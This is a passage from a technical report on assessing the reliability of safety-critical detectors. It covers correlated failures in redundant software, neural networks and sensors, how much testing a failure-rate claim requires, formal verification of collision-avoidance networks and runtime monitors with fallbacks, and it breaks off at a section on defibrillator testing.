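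Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program failed on 71 cases, and two programs from the other university failed on the same 71, so a vote among those three would have had no correct answer to choose from in those cases.

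The shared faults came from the difficulty of the problem. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer works with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson found that neither fault could be attributed to the specification.

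The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and the experiment covered a single task. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may improve reliability less than the independence formula predicts. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected under independence. Two-out-of-three voting still reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad version, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged 173 failures, so voting was modestly better than a typical version.

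### Correlated errors in learned perception

There is even more reason to expect shared errors from neural networks, because developers often train them on the same public data. Gottschalk and colleagues describe this effect using the correlation ρ between two networks' errors. If each network fails with a small probability p, the probability that both fail is about ρp + p², so ρ plays the same role as β in the beta-factor model.

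In experiments with pairs of small networks trained to recognise handwritten letters and everyday objects, the correlation between the two networks' errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Using separate training data reduced the correlation somewhat, while changing the architecture barely affected it. With a correlation of 0.6 and an error rate of 1% for each network, both fail in 0.6% of cases, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. The second network then removes only about 40% of the first one's errors.

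Those were simple networks, but later studies also found widespread correlation. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found strong correlations between similar networks trained on the same images and weaker ones between different types of model. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator. The best pair, which had different architectures, shared errors on about 7% of objects, while two detectors from the same family shared errors on 16%. However, the pair with the most shared errors also had different architectures, so using different architectures does not guarantee fewer shared errors.

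A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models answered 84% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Sensors that work on different physical principles should do better than networks that look at the same image. Cao and colleagues ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on a public driving dataset and recorded which of its 187,544 objects each one found. The last column of the table is the product of the two miss rates, which is how often both detectors would miss the same object if their misses were independent.

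| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

These miss rates come from single frames and count an object as missed if the detector places it too inaccurately, so they are not the miss rates of a braking system. Distance makes objects harder for both sensors to detect, which explains part of the overlap in the last row, but at every range the two sensors both miss an object more often than independence predicts. Under 10 m, the correlation is about 0.16, well below the figures for pairs of networks on the same images but three times the β of 5% used above.

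The sensors are also least redundant at long range, where a warning would be most useful. Both found 71% of objects within 10 m, but only 19% of those beyond 50 m. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise finds that the overlap between camera and lidar is mostly close to the car.

### Disagreement, blockage and silent failure

An assessor needs to know what a fused detector does when its sensors disagree. Some machines have a safe response. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that runs two programs and turns the signals red if their results differ. In the flap controls of the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement disconnects the system, and backup procedures allow the crew to land safely. A car at speed has no such response, because braking may cause a rear-end collision and not braking may kill a pedestrian.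 The manufacturer should therefore be able to state which sensor prevails, for which objects and at what distances, and show how often each kind of disagreement occurs. Cao and colleagues found that the camera alone detected 17% of traffic cones but only 3% of trucks, so a single rule for all objects would work poorly.

If a two-out-of-three detector knows that one of its sensors is blocked, it can require both remaining channels to agree, which raises misses from 0.7% to 9.75% in the example above, or accept an alarm from either, which raises false alarms from 0.03% to 2%. An assessor should ask which it does and whether the result still meets the acceptance threshold. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the example of mud on a camera lens. A system that builds one picture from camera, radar and lidar together probably can't cope with the loss, but one with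 a separate radar and lidar channel might. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers, since the number of sensors is a poor guide to that coverage.

Silent failures are the hardest to catch. If one of three channels stops reporting danger and nobody notices, the detector becomes a two-out-of-two system. Its misses rise to 9.75%, but its false alarms fall from 0.03% to 0.01%, so it seems to its users to have improved. A frozen camera can keep sending images that look normal. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) points out that even when the camera works, an object detector can miss a pedestrian without warning. A false reading can be just as hard to notice if it isn't checked against another reading. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, acted on a single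 angle-of-attack sensor.

Fusion can hide such faults. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) observe that methods that compensate for a degraded sensor may not identify it, so the car may keep driving with less redundancy than its approval assumed. They released software with 94 routines that add faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data at four levels of severity. An assessor can use tools like this to corrupt one sensor's data at a time, then several together, and measure how much detection worsens and how long the system takes to report the fault.

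## How much testing a claimed failure rate requires

However a designer combines sensors, someone has to claim a maximum failure rate for the finished detector. The most direct way to check the claim is to run the detector many times and count the failures.

### The zero-failure test

Call each occasion on which the detector has to get the answer right a demand, and suppose it fails on a share p of demands, independently each time. It then gets through n demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester chooses n so that a detector with failure rate p would pass with a probability of only α, which gives

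n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

An α of 5%, or 95% confidence, means that a detector that falls short of the claim has at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/p, which is known as the rule of three. Conversely, n demands without a failure support a claimed failure rate of 3/n. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

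| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free test, 95% confidence | Failure-free test, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 demands | 2,995 demands | 4,603 demands |
| One in a billion hours | 3.0 billion hours (342,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) |

SIL 3 allows at most one failure in 1,000 demands, and testing for that rate takes a few thousand demands, which is manageable. If every demand is a real danger, passing the test puts the lower confidence limit on sensitivity at 99.9%, the lowest true sensitivity compatible with the result at the stated confidence. The same calculation determines sample sizes for defibrillator tests.

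The test can fail good detectors. One that fails once in 10,000 demands, ten times better than the claim, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 demands. To have a 95% chance of passing, a detector must be 58 times better than the claim. A tester can plan to tolerate one failure, which raises the requirement to about 4,740 demands. The tester has to decide this before testing starts, because extending the test only after seeing a failure gives a bad detector a second chance to pass.

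### Rates beyond the reach of testing

The usual limit for catastrophic failures of aircraft systems is one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines the obvious ways to shorten the test. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the average wait is still 114 years. Testing faster than real time helps if the system is idle most of the time. If it receives one input a day and each test takes 0.1 s, 1.3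 years of testing is enough. A flight-control computer that handles ten inputs a second has no idle time to skip.

Engineers can also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the decline in the failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. On that curve, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

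Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayes' theorem. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, a system therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about a one-in-1,000 chance of surviving another million. A good development process adds limited assurance. If ten earlier products from the same process all met the target, similar reasoning gives a one-in-12 chance that the next one won't.

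Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the lowest failure rate one can credibly claim depends on the system and the available evidence. They reject the conclusion, drawn by many engineers, that no claim better than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands is ever credible. Cheap computing now allows far longer simulated tests. The weak point then becomes the test equipment, including the oracle, the program that decides whether each answer was right. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

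The same arithmetic applies to cars. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they match or beat American human drivers. The rates in the table are for human drivers in 2013, per 100 million miles, and all the results are at 95% confidence.

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
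|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to reach the first figure on deaths and about 500 years to reach the last. Kalra and Paddock call even these results optimistic, partly because the calculations assume a fixed human death rate, although it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994.

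A large fleet used by customers accumulates operating hours much faster. Ten million cars driven for an hour a day would log 4.6 billion hours in 15 months, but the customers would already have taken the risk that the test was supposed to rule out.

### Counting milder events

*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* (Bishop, 2016), a mailing-list reply to the RAND report, suggests counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags will still prevent deaths in most crashes, so a low crash rate should mean a low death rate. About a million miles would then be enough, and 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could cover that in a year.

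The argument holds only if the ratio of crashes to deaths is stable. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for each death, but automated cars may crash in different ways. A car that crashed half as often, with each crash three times as likely to kill, would pass the test based on crash rate and kill 50% more people.

Engineers can also estimate the collision rate from near misses. They record how close each encounter came to a collision, fit a curve to the closest ones and extrapolate to contact. This works reasonably well for a detector that tends to brake slightly late, because its safety margins shrink gradually. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that software usually fails on particular combinations of events, with no rising stress beforehand. For example, a detector that can't recognise an overturned lorry may keep wide safety margins until it encounters one.

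### Starting from a partial belief

An assessor usually knows something about a detector before the test, such as how its developers built it and how similar products performed. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which few assessors could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial prior belief. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gave an early formal treatment.

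Suppose the claim is one failure in 1,000 demands, and the assessor is 90% confident that the true rate is no worse than one in 10,000. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest confidence after the test. If no failures occur, this worst-case prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10% just above one in 1,000, where a bad detector has the best chance of passing unnoticed. After n failure-free demands, confidence in the claim is

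0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands needs 830 demands without a failure to become 95% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000. The zero-failure test, which ignores prior belief, needs 2,995. The proportional saving is the same for a claim of one failure in a billion hours, if the assessor starts out 90% confident of one in ten billion. That test still takes 830 million hours, or about 95,000 years, so it remains impossible. An assessor who starts out 95% confident of the lower rate needs no test at all, so the result depends heavily on the basis for the initial belief.

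A single failure sharply reduces the confidence this method gives. The method was originally used for nuclear protection systems, which are supposed to pass testing without failures, but *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) extends it to cars, which do fail in testing. In the example above, suppose the assessor also rules out failure rates below one in a million. If the detector fails on the next demand after 830 good ones, confidence drops from 95% to 2%, and it takes about 6,800 more failure-free demands to restore it. Confidence drops this far because, after a failure, the worst-case prior assumes that good detectors fail only once in a million demands, so a good detector would be very unlikely to fail this early.

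Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that less detailed failure records can make a detector look better, even to an assessor who reasons cautiously throughout. If the log records only "one failure", confidence can recover with further testing. If it records that the failure was a false alarm, the assessor has to consider that good detectors may never raise false alarms. In that worst case, confidence drops to zero and further testing cannot restore it. With the detailed log, confidence can recover only if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of error.

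### Making failures common in simulation

In simulation, engineers can choose which cases to test. With importance sampling, they draw difficult cases more often than they occur in real operation, then weight each failure by the case's probability in real operation divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose one drive in 10,000 combines low sun with a wet road, and a detector fails on 1% of those drives and no others. Its true failure rate is one in a million, so engineers would need 100 million ordinary drives to see 100 failures. If half the simulated drives have those conditions, 20,000 are enough. Each failure then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, which equals the true rate of one in a million.

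But engineers have to know which situations are likely to cause failures. Suppose the detector also fails every time in some other situation that occurs once in 100,000 drives. The 10,000 simulated drives without low sun and a wet road have only about a 10% chance of including it, so the estimate would probably still be one in a million, when the true rate is 11 times that.

An algorithm can do part of the search for failures. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, applied one to a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The algorithm chooses simulated approaches that help locate the boundary between success and failure, fits a simple model of where the network fails, and averages that model's predictions over the expected mix of approaches to estimate the failure rate. After 33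 rounds, the estimate was 58 failures per 10,000 approaches, when the limit was one per 10,000. The researchers had stopped the algorithm early to show how to respond to a bad result, for example by using the network only within 2 nautical miles of the runway.

The estimate depends on the assumed mix of approaches, which in this example varied only in distance and glide angle. It also assumes that the network fails on simulated images as it would on real ones. Flight tests can check this second assumption only roughly. The network's test set contained 3,488 real images, but they came from nine flights. If each flight counts as one independent trial, nine flawless flights would only show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 28%.

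### Dividing the claim among layers

Durand and colleagues could set a limit as loose as one in 10,000 because other equipment checks the network's output. Adding independent checks is a common way to make a strict target manageable. If two layers fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. Demonstrating each layer's failure rate with 95% confidence takes only 300,000 failure-free hours of testing, which 100 copies could complete in about four months.

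Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did not fail independently, and Butler and Finelli show why testing can't establish independence at these rates. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who took that as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate of three in 100 million hours, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher. To rule out this error, they would have to measure the joint failure rate directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

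Using more than one layer is still worthwhile. Two layers with an error correlation of 0.16, the figure for camera and lidar at close range, would fail together about one-sixth as often as either would alone. That improvement is far smaller than the 100,000-fold improvement that independent errors would give.

### "Bounding the Black Box"

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate for learned systems that would cover failure rates as low as one in a billion. A public authority sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer takes a sample of images that the network classifies correctly, makes many disturbed copies of each, and records the network's highest score for a wrong answer on each copy. For each image, the developer fits a bell curve to these scores and uses it to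 estimate the probability that a disturbance would cause an error. The average of these probabilities across all the images, plus a safety margin, must not exceed the acceptable rate.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent measurements between 0 and 1. The probability that their average falls short of the true value by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Levy and Perl observe that a developer can use the inequality to calculate the sample size in advance for a rate of one in a billion at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. Setting t to 10⁻⁹ gives

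n = ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

That would take 73,000 years at a million images a second, even without the disturbed copies. The exact binomial test needs 4.6 billion images, which would take 77 minutes at the same speed. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many more because it allows for measurements that vary as widely as possible between 0 and 1, while measurements of rare failures vary very little.

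Switching to the exact test would correct the calculation, but it would still require 4.6 billion independent images. The disturbed copies can't replace them, because the network might be stable around almost every image and still fail completely on one in a hundred million.

There are other problems:

- The sample includes only images that the network already classifies correctly. A network that misses 5% of pedestrians in undisturbed images could still pass, so the certificate concerns stability and doesn't establish sensitivity.
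- The target is one failure in a billion hours, but the procedure measures errors per image. At ten images a second, one error in a billion images could mean one every 28,000 hours.
- A probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations out on a bell curve, where a sample of ordinary size has no data. If one disturbance in 10,000 produced a wildly different score, a check on 1,000 copies would usually miss it.

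The assumption that scores follow a bell curve can fail even in the middle of the distribution. *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) uses this assumption to estimate limits on the failure rate from a few hundred cases. In its breast-cancer data, the scores for malignant samples passed a statistical check of the assumption, but the scores for benign samples did not.

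Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method depends on the bell curve and that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative. They cite a comparison on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance in which the method came within 1% of exact results, but an error of that size could be ten million times the target rate. They report no measurements for their braking example, which they call a proof of concept.

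The certificate therefore doesn't work for a failure rate of one in a billion. It is more plausible as a stability test with a limit of 1%, for which Hoeffding's inequality requires about 23,000 images. Requiring an authority to state the acceptable failure rate before testing begins is also sound and doesn't depend on the statistics.

### Test cases and real operation

All these methods assume that test cases resemble those the detector will meet and occur in the same proportions. Importance sampling can correct the proportions, but only if engineers know the real ones.

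A detector's overall failure rate is an average over situations, weighted by how common each one is. Suppose a detector fails on one demand in 10,000 in clear weather and one in 100 in snow. If 1% of test demands involve snow, the overall rate is about one in 5,000, well within a limit of one in 1,000. Where 20% of demands involve snow, the same detector fails on about one demand in 480, which exceeds the limit.

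Engineers can recalculate the failure rate for a different mix of weather if they recorded the weather during the test and tested enough in snow. They can't recalculate it for situations the test never included, because the test provides no evidence about them. If such a situation arises in one hour in a million, the detector might fail every time, which would mean a thousand failures in a billion hours. A claim of one failure in a billion hours therefore needs an argument that untested situations are extremely rare or that the detector handles them safely.

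A software update changes the detector, so earlier test results apply to a different product. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without failure. Salako and Muhammad cite methods for carrying over some of the earlier evidence, but these require reason to believe that the change was an improvement. That is harder to argue for a neural network, because retraining can change its behaviour in situations the developer did not mean to affect.

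Frequent updates can therefore make even modest claims hard to test. The 100 cars in the RAND calculation would cover 1.8 million miles a month, just over the 1.6 million needed to test the claim about crashes. With monthly updates, they would finish testing each version about when the next one replaced it.

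## Mathematical proof and monitors that run alongside a learned detector

Testing covers only a sample of a detector's possible inputs. For some neural networks, engineers can prove that every input in a stated range leads to an acceptable output. This is called formal verification.

### Proofs about collision avoidance

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that gives unmanned aircraft turning instructions. An early design stored its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 small networks to replace it, using under 3 MB in total. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of those networks.

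Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft, its direction θ, its relative heading ψ, and the two aircraft's speeds, v_own and v_int. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used. The network scores five options (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the option with the lowest score becomes the new advice.

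One property is that the network never chooses "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In feet, radians and feet per second, it reads:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

The solver looks for a counterexample, an input in this range for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If it shows that none exists, the property holds.

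The difficulty comes from the network's 300 internal units. Each computes a weighted sum and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Once the solver selects one of these two cases for every unit, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and a standard algorithm can solve them. But 300 units give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

Most combinations are impossible. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b + 1, with a between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 2. The result can be anything from −1 to 3, so both cases are possible. If an earlier split has limited a to at least 0.5, the result can't be negative, and only one case remains. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units was enough to determine the cases for all the others.

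They proved the head-on property for all 42 networks to which it applied, in under eight hours altogether. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on four. They also found an input for which one network contradicted the original table, and planned to retrain that network.

A third property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option for a distant, slow aircraft, failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers then judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. That may well be right, but an assessor should ask developers to commit to the properties before running the solver, since otherwise they can explain away any failure.

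The head-on property is also weaker than it sounds. At those speeds, the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more and would meet in less than a second, too soon for even a strong turn of 3° per second to change the heading much. The proof rules out an absurd answer, but proving that the advice comes early enough to prevent a collision would also require a model of how both aircraft move.

### What verifiers handle now

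Leading tools now mostly calculate upper and lower limits on each layer's output for a whole range of inputs. If the limits on the final scores show that the property holds, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the tool splits the problem into cases and repeats the calculation for each, often handling many cases at once on a graphics processor.

An annual competition compares these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in total. The ACAS Xu networks, with 13,000 parameters each, are now among the smaller entries. The largest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though the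 tools can't necessarily solve every problem about a network in the competition.

The time limit for ACAS Xu averages about two minutes per problem. In 2017, Reluplex took 2.7 hours per network on the property about distant aircraft. MathWorks now has a software tutorial on verifying ACAS Xu, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

A proof is only as reliable as the tool that produced it. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Many tools reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, so a borderline verdict can depend on the software that runs the network. An assessor should ask whether the proof covers the network as it runs on the detector's hardware, and whether a separate, simpler program can check the proof.

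### Properties that nobody can write down

Engineers can formalise "advise a turn when another aircraft is near" because distance is one of the network's inputs. The inputs to a camera network are pixel values, and no known formula separates images with a pedestrian from images without one, which is why engineers use a network for the task.

Most of the competition's image problems therefore concern stability, meaning whether a network's answer for a given image can change when the pixels change slightly. In one set, each pixel can change by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The two networks in that set classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and proving their answers stable wouldn't make them more accurate.

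A cleverer approach adds a second network that generates road images from five numbers: the distance to the vehicle ahead and four that control the surroundings. The verifier treats both networks as one and tries to prove that the estimated distance stays close to the distance given to the generator. The property is therefore stated in real-world terms, but a proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

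Developers usually write such requirements as test scores instead. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel specify a hypothetical network that reads airport signs. The network must process an image within 100 milliseconds and find more than 95% of the signs in a dataset. The second requirement can only be tested statistically.

### Monitor, switch and fallback

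Designers can limit the harm from a learned component's errors even if nobody can prove the component correct. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes an architecture from an aviation standard, ASTM F3269, that treats the learned component's output as untrustworthy. A runtime monitor, made of conventional software that developers certify separately, checks the component during operation. When the monitor raises an alarm, a switch hands control to a trusted fallback, which can do less but behaves predictably. The safety case then depends mainly on the monitor, the switch and the fallback.

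The fallback has to suit the situation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

It also has to act within the time budget, B. The monitor raises an alarm a time t_m after the first detectable sign of trouble, the switch takes a further t_s, and the fallback needs a recovery time t_r before its action takes effect. These steps follow one another, so the system is in time only if

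t_m + t_s + t_r ≤ B

Each term should be a worst-case value, because an average can hide the occasions when the system is too late.

For the braking car at 60 km/h whose sensors reach 25 m, B is 0.46 s. If the fallback takes 0.3 s of that, the monitor and switch share the remaining 0.16 s. A monitor that waits 0.1 s for a second reading leaves 0.06 s for the switch. The fallback can save time by running continuously in the background, so that it has a decision ready when it takes over.

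### Monitoring the conditions

He and Schumann, who work at NASA's Ames Research Center, apply the architecture to an aircraft that steers along a runway's centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera on the wing. In simulation, one network performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens, while another was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor switches between them and uses the fallback if neither is suitable.

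One of its rules allows a switch to the second network only if the image has been blurred for at least 10 s and that network has been inactive for 20 s. These waits prevent rapid switching back and forth. They are tolerable for an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, which covers 50 m in 10 s, but would be too long for a braking car. He and Schumann give no miss or false-alarm rates for the monitor.

*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) reports test results for a design from the French technology company Thales and the research institute SystemX. The design combines three monitors. One checks the present moment, one looks for patterns such as oscillation in the recent past, and one extrapolates trends into the near future. Kaakai and Raffi argue that persistent errors are a greater concern than a single wrong output, which a well-designed system can survive.

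The first monitor was tried on a network that inspects welds at a Renault factory. The monitor measures each image's brightness and blur and raises an alarm outside the range in which the network performed well. It is an out-of-distribution monitor, meaning it looks for inputs unlike those the network can handle. LNE, a French testing laboratory, evaluated it on 11,000 images. Its sensitivity ranged from 90% for vertical blur to 100% for excessive brightness, but between 21% and 32% of its alarms were false. The monitors for the past and future were still in development.

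The false-alarm problem could be much worse in service. If half the test images were too bright, the brightness result would mean a false alarm on a third of the good images. At that false-alarm rate, if only 1% of images in service were too bright, about 97% of the alarms would be false.

### A guaranteed limit on false alarms

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor with a mathematical limit on false alarms. The monitor checks a barrier certificate, a function that gives every state of a machine a score of at least 0 and every unsafe state a score of at least 1. If the expected score never rises from one step to the next, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting score. A machine that starts at 0.05 then has at least a 95% chance of staying safe.

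When engineers fit the certificate to data, the condition about the expected score may fail in operation. The monitor tracks evidence against that condition with a number that starts at 1. After each step, it multiplies this number by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in the score and λ is a weight chosen from earlier data. If λ is 5, a rise in the score from 0.10 to 0.12 multiplies the number by 1.1, and a fall from 0.10 to 0.08 multiplies it by 0.9.

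If the certificate is valid, the total isn't expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. Raising an alarm when the total reaches 20 therefore keeps the false-alarm probability within 5% for the whole run, even though the monitor checks after every step. Unlike Wald's sequential test, the monitor doesn't require knowing how the readings behave under danger.

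The researchers tested it on three small mathematical systems and a simulated robot arm. With valid certificates and a 5% limit, the worst starting point produced false alarms in 0.9% of runs. In a system with a faulty learned certificate, 43% of runs became unsafe, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%.

However, the guarantee concerns whether the certificate holds, not whether the system is in danger. When the researchers added a disturbance that made one certificate invalid, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but none of those runs became unsafe, so to an operator these would have been nuisance alarms.

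The researchers tested the robot arm with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push. When nothing stopped it, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. The researchers compared three ways of setting the alarm level over a 15-second run.

| Alarm level during the run | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs with an alarm | Faulty runs that left the workspace despite the stop |
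|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 137 | 19 |
| Stays at 10 | 10% | 131 | 40 |
| Falls from 546 to 10 | 10% | 63 | 65 |

A low initial level catches more faults in time but weakens the guarantee. None of the settings produced an alarm in 30 fault-free runs, but this shows only, at 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below about 10%, so a low initial level could still cause more false alarms. Even with the low initial level, the arm sometimes left the workspace within 2 s, before enough evidence had built up. In those runs, the monitor's delay alone exceeded the time available.

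The limit also applies to each run separately. At 240 runs an hour, a 10% limit allows 24 false alarms an hour. Allowing only one per 1,000 hours would require raising the alarm level from 10 to 240,000. If the evidence grows by a constant factor at each step, an alarm would then take 5.4 times as long.

### The monitor's own errors

A monitor is also a detector, with its own misses and false alarms. Suppose a learned component fails on one demand in 1,000, and its monitor catches 90% of these failures but also raises a false alarm on 1% of demands. If the fallback causes harm one time in 50, the rate of harm falls from 10 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000, with false alarms causing most of what remains. If the fallback causes harm one time in ten, the rate is about 12 in 10,000, which is worse than having no monitor.

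A monitor can be much simpler than the component it checks when failures have a measurable cause, such as darkness or dirt, or when safety depends on a quantity such as speed or distance. For example, a few lines of conventional code can measure brightness, and an assessor can read them. But if a network misses a pedestrian in a clear, well-lit image, a monitor would have to recognise pedestrians itself to catch the error. Such a monitor may need to be a learned component too. One version of Dmitriev and colleagues' airport-sign network, for instance, is a safety monitor that brakes the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign if the pilot doesn't respond, and it is as hard to verify as any other learned component.

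A monitor can also be easier to test, because it may need only modest sensitivity. If it detects all of 29 independent failures of the learned component, testers can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is at least 90%. Those failures must resemble the ones that will occur in service, and developers shouldn't have used them to design the monitor. Kaakai and Raffi also require that the monitor share no dangerous failure with the component it watches. For example, if the monitor and the network both receive the same frozen camera image, the monitor may not detect the fault.

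## Tests on recorded cases: automated defibrillators

Deciding whether a heart rhythm needs a shock requires medical judgement, and nobody has a formula for it that a verifier could check. Developers therefore test defibrillator detectors on heart recordings that doctors have labelled.

### Shock or no shock

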